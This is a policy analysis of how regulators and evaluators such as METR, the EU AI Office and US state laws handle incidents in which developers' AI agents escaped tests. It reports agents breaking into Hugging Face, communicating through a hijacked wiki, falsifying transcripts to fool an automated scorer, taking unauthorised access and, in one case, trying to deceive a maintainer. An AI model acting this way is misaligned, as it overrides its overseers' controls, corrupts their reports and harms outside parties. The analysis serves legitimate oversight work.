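METR had already said that a full investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). The work could take weeks or months. OpenAI provided conversations with nine researchers and most of the relevant transcripts, but not the main model or its training data.

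### Wider access at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, comes closer to that standard. It runs for eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic permits its employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. The investigation was useful even before it began, because Anthropic found its January incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

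METR's other recent work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal risk report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). These older terms let Anthropic veto publication, but it made no redactions.

In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen extensive non-public data for the study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers.

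METR could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot see enough of the evidence to judge whether METR or Anthropic is right.

### The European Commission's powers

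Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to check general-purpose AI models without a developer's invitation. Its AI Office enforces the rules for these models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The office can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how the Commission appoints independent experts and how developers must give access to their models. Because the Commission appoints these experts, they would have less reason than METR to worry about whether a developer will invite them back.

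Developers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked these developers extra questions. The office has also launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This could help with containment, because staff may know about a weakness long before outsiders do. Months before the attacks, for example, OpenAI employees warned executives internally about security.

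Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's questions to leading developers include whether models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

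### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

All the break-ins happened during tests, and the Act has an exemption for research. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another provision excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

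On the narrow reading of the Act, a developer's duties start when it places a model on the market. Huxiu's Chinese-language analysis, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so on this reading the duties might never have applied to it.

On the broader reading, which Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the Commission's plans, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading has some support because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues describe as publicly deployed. The exemption is harder to apply to a model already on the market, even if the developer is using it in a test.

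The provision on real-world testing may not cover this case. The agents plainly acted in the real world, but OpenAI had not set out to test them there. A regulator could argue that the effects matter more than the intent, while OpenAI could reply that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world test.

There is a reasonable case for some exemption, since legal duties on every experiment would burden researchers whose models pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their models online may be liable under the AI Act even with the exemption. It would be odd for the law to cover them but not a developer testing its most capable model with the safeguards off.

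### What a developer has to report

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An escape that does little damage does not clearly fit any of these categories. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the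 attack.

OpenAI has also filed an EU report on a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report promptly.

In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three laws define such incidents in the same four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that meets all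 of the following conditions:

1. It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the Hugging Face attack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the first, because no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. That evidence appeared in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified parts they found were small tests meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls. The third condition is still the hardest to meet, because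 the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The other incidents fit the reporting criteria even less well. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four cases. At UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer, but the law covers deception of the developer. A model could therefore break into several companies without creating a duty to report under these laws, as long as it was open with its developer and nobody was hurt.

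Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to cover unexpected or dangerous behaviour before anyone suffers serious harm, including in models that are not public. A wider duty gives developers a reason to test less, since they must report whatever their tests reveal. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, and a brief first notice followed by a fuller report once the emergency is over.

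US officials have other ways to get information. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. A subpoena like the one Alabama's attorney general issued can cover decisions that METR's investigators had agreed not to examine.

### What the developers disclosed voluntarily

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in within days of discovering it, and Anthropic did the same with its first three incidents. Anthropic took weeks to disclose the January incident, and OpenAI took much longer to disclose the warnings it had missed.

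| Event | When the organisation knew | When it told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see agents exchanging notes and going online | Late May | August 26 | About three months |
| OpenAI lets an evaluation continue after an alert | June 27 | August 26 | 60 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | July 24 | July 30 | 6 days |
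| UK AISI's incident | July 28 | August 4 | 7 days |
| Anthropic's January incident | August | September | Weeks |

Hugging Face had already published its account when OpenAI came forward, and it would probably have identified the attacker eventually. But nobody outside OpenAI could have revealed the May sighting or the June 27 decision without help from someone inside. A law that covers only harm to outsiders would not cover events like these, even though they are the ones that could prompt a repair before a break-in.

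Speed also made some disclosures less reliable. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to publish quickly, and it later had to correct that analysis. Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice followed by a full report, which would reduce the pressure to explain everything at once.

### Attempts at a common standard

Outsiders also have no agreed way to compare incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has a scale for loss of control that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control are fundamentally compromised. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on August 6, 2026, placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI incidents at Level 2. An incident reaches that level when the behaviour moves from a test environment to real systems and several warning signs point to the same problem. In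 these cases, the problem was that agents had acquired access nobody had authorised.

IST found that in every case some classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet. It was most concerned about the UK AISI incident, because the agent tried to manipulate a person. It also considered UK AISI's report the most thorough of the disclosures and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain.

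The classification is useful as a warning, but it puts agents that defeated a boundary at the same level as agents that used an open connection. IST also had to rely on early accounts. It counted 17 unsanctioned actions at UK AISI, a count that has since risen to 19. It also wrote before OpenAI published its technical report and before Anthropic found the January incident.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an agreement between governments called the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its value for containment will depend on whether it covers models that developers use only internally, and whether inspectors can come without the developer's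 invitation. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.
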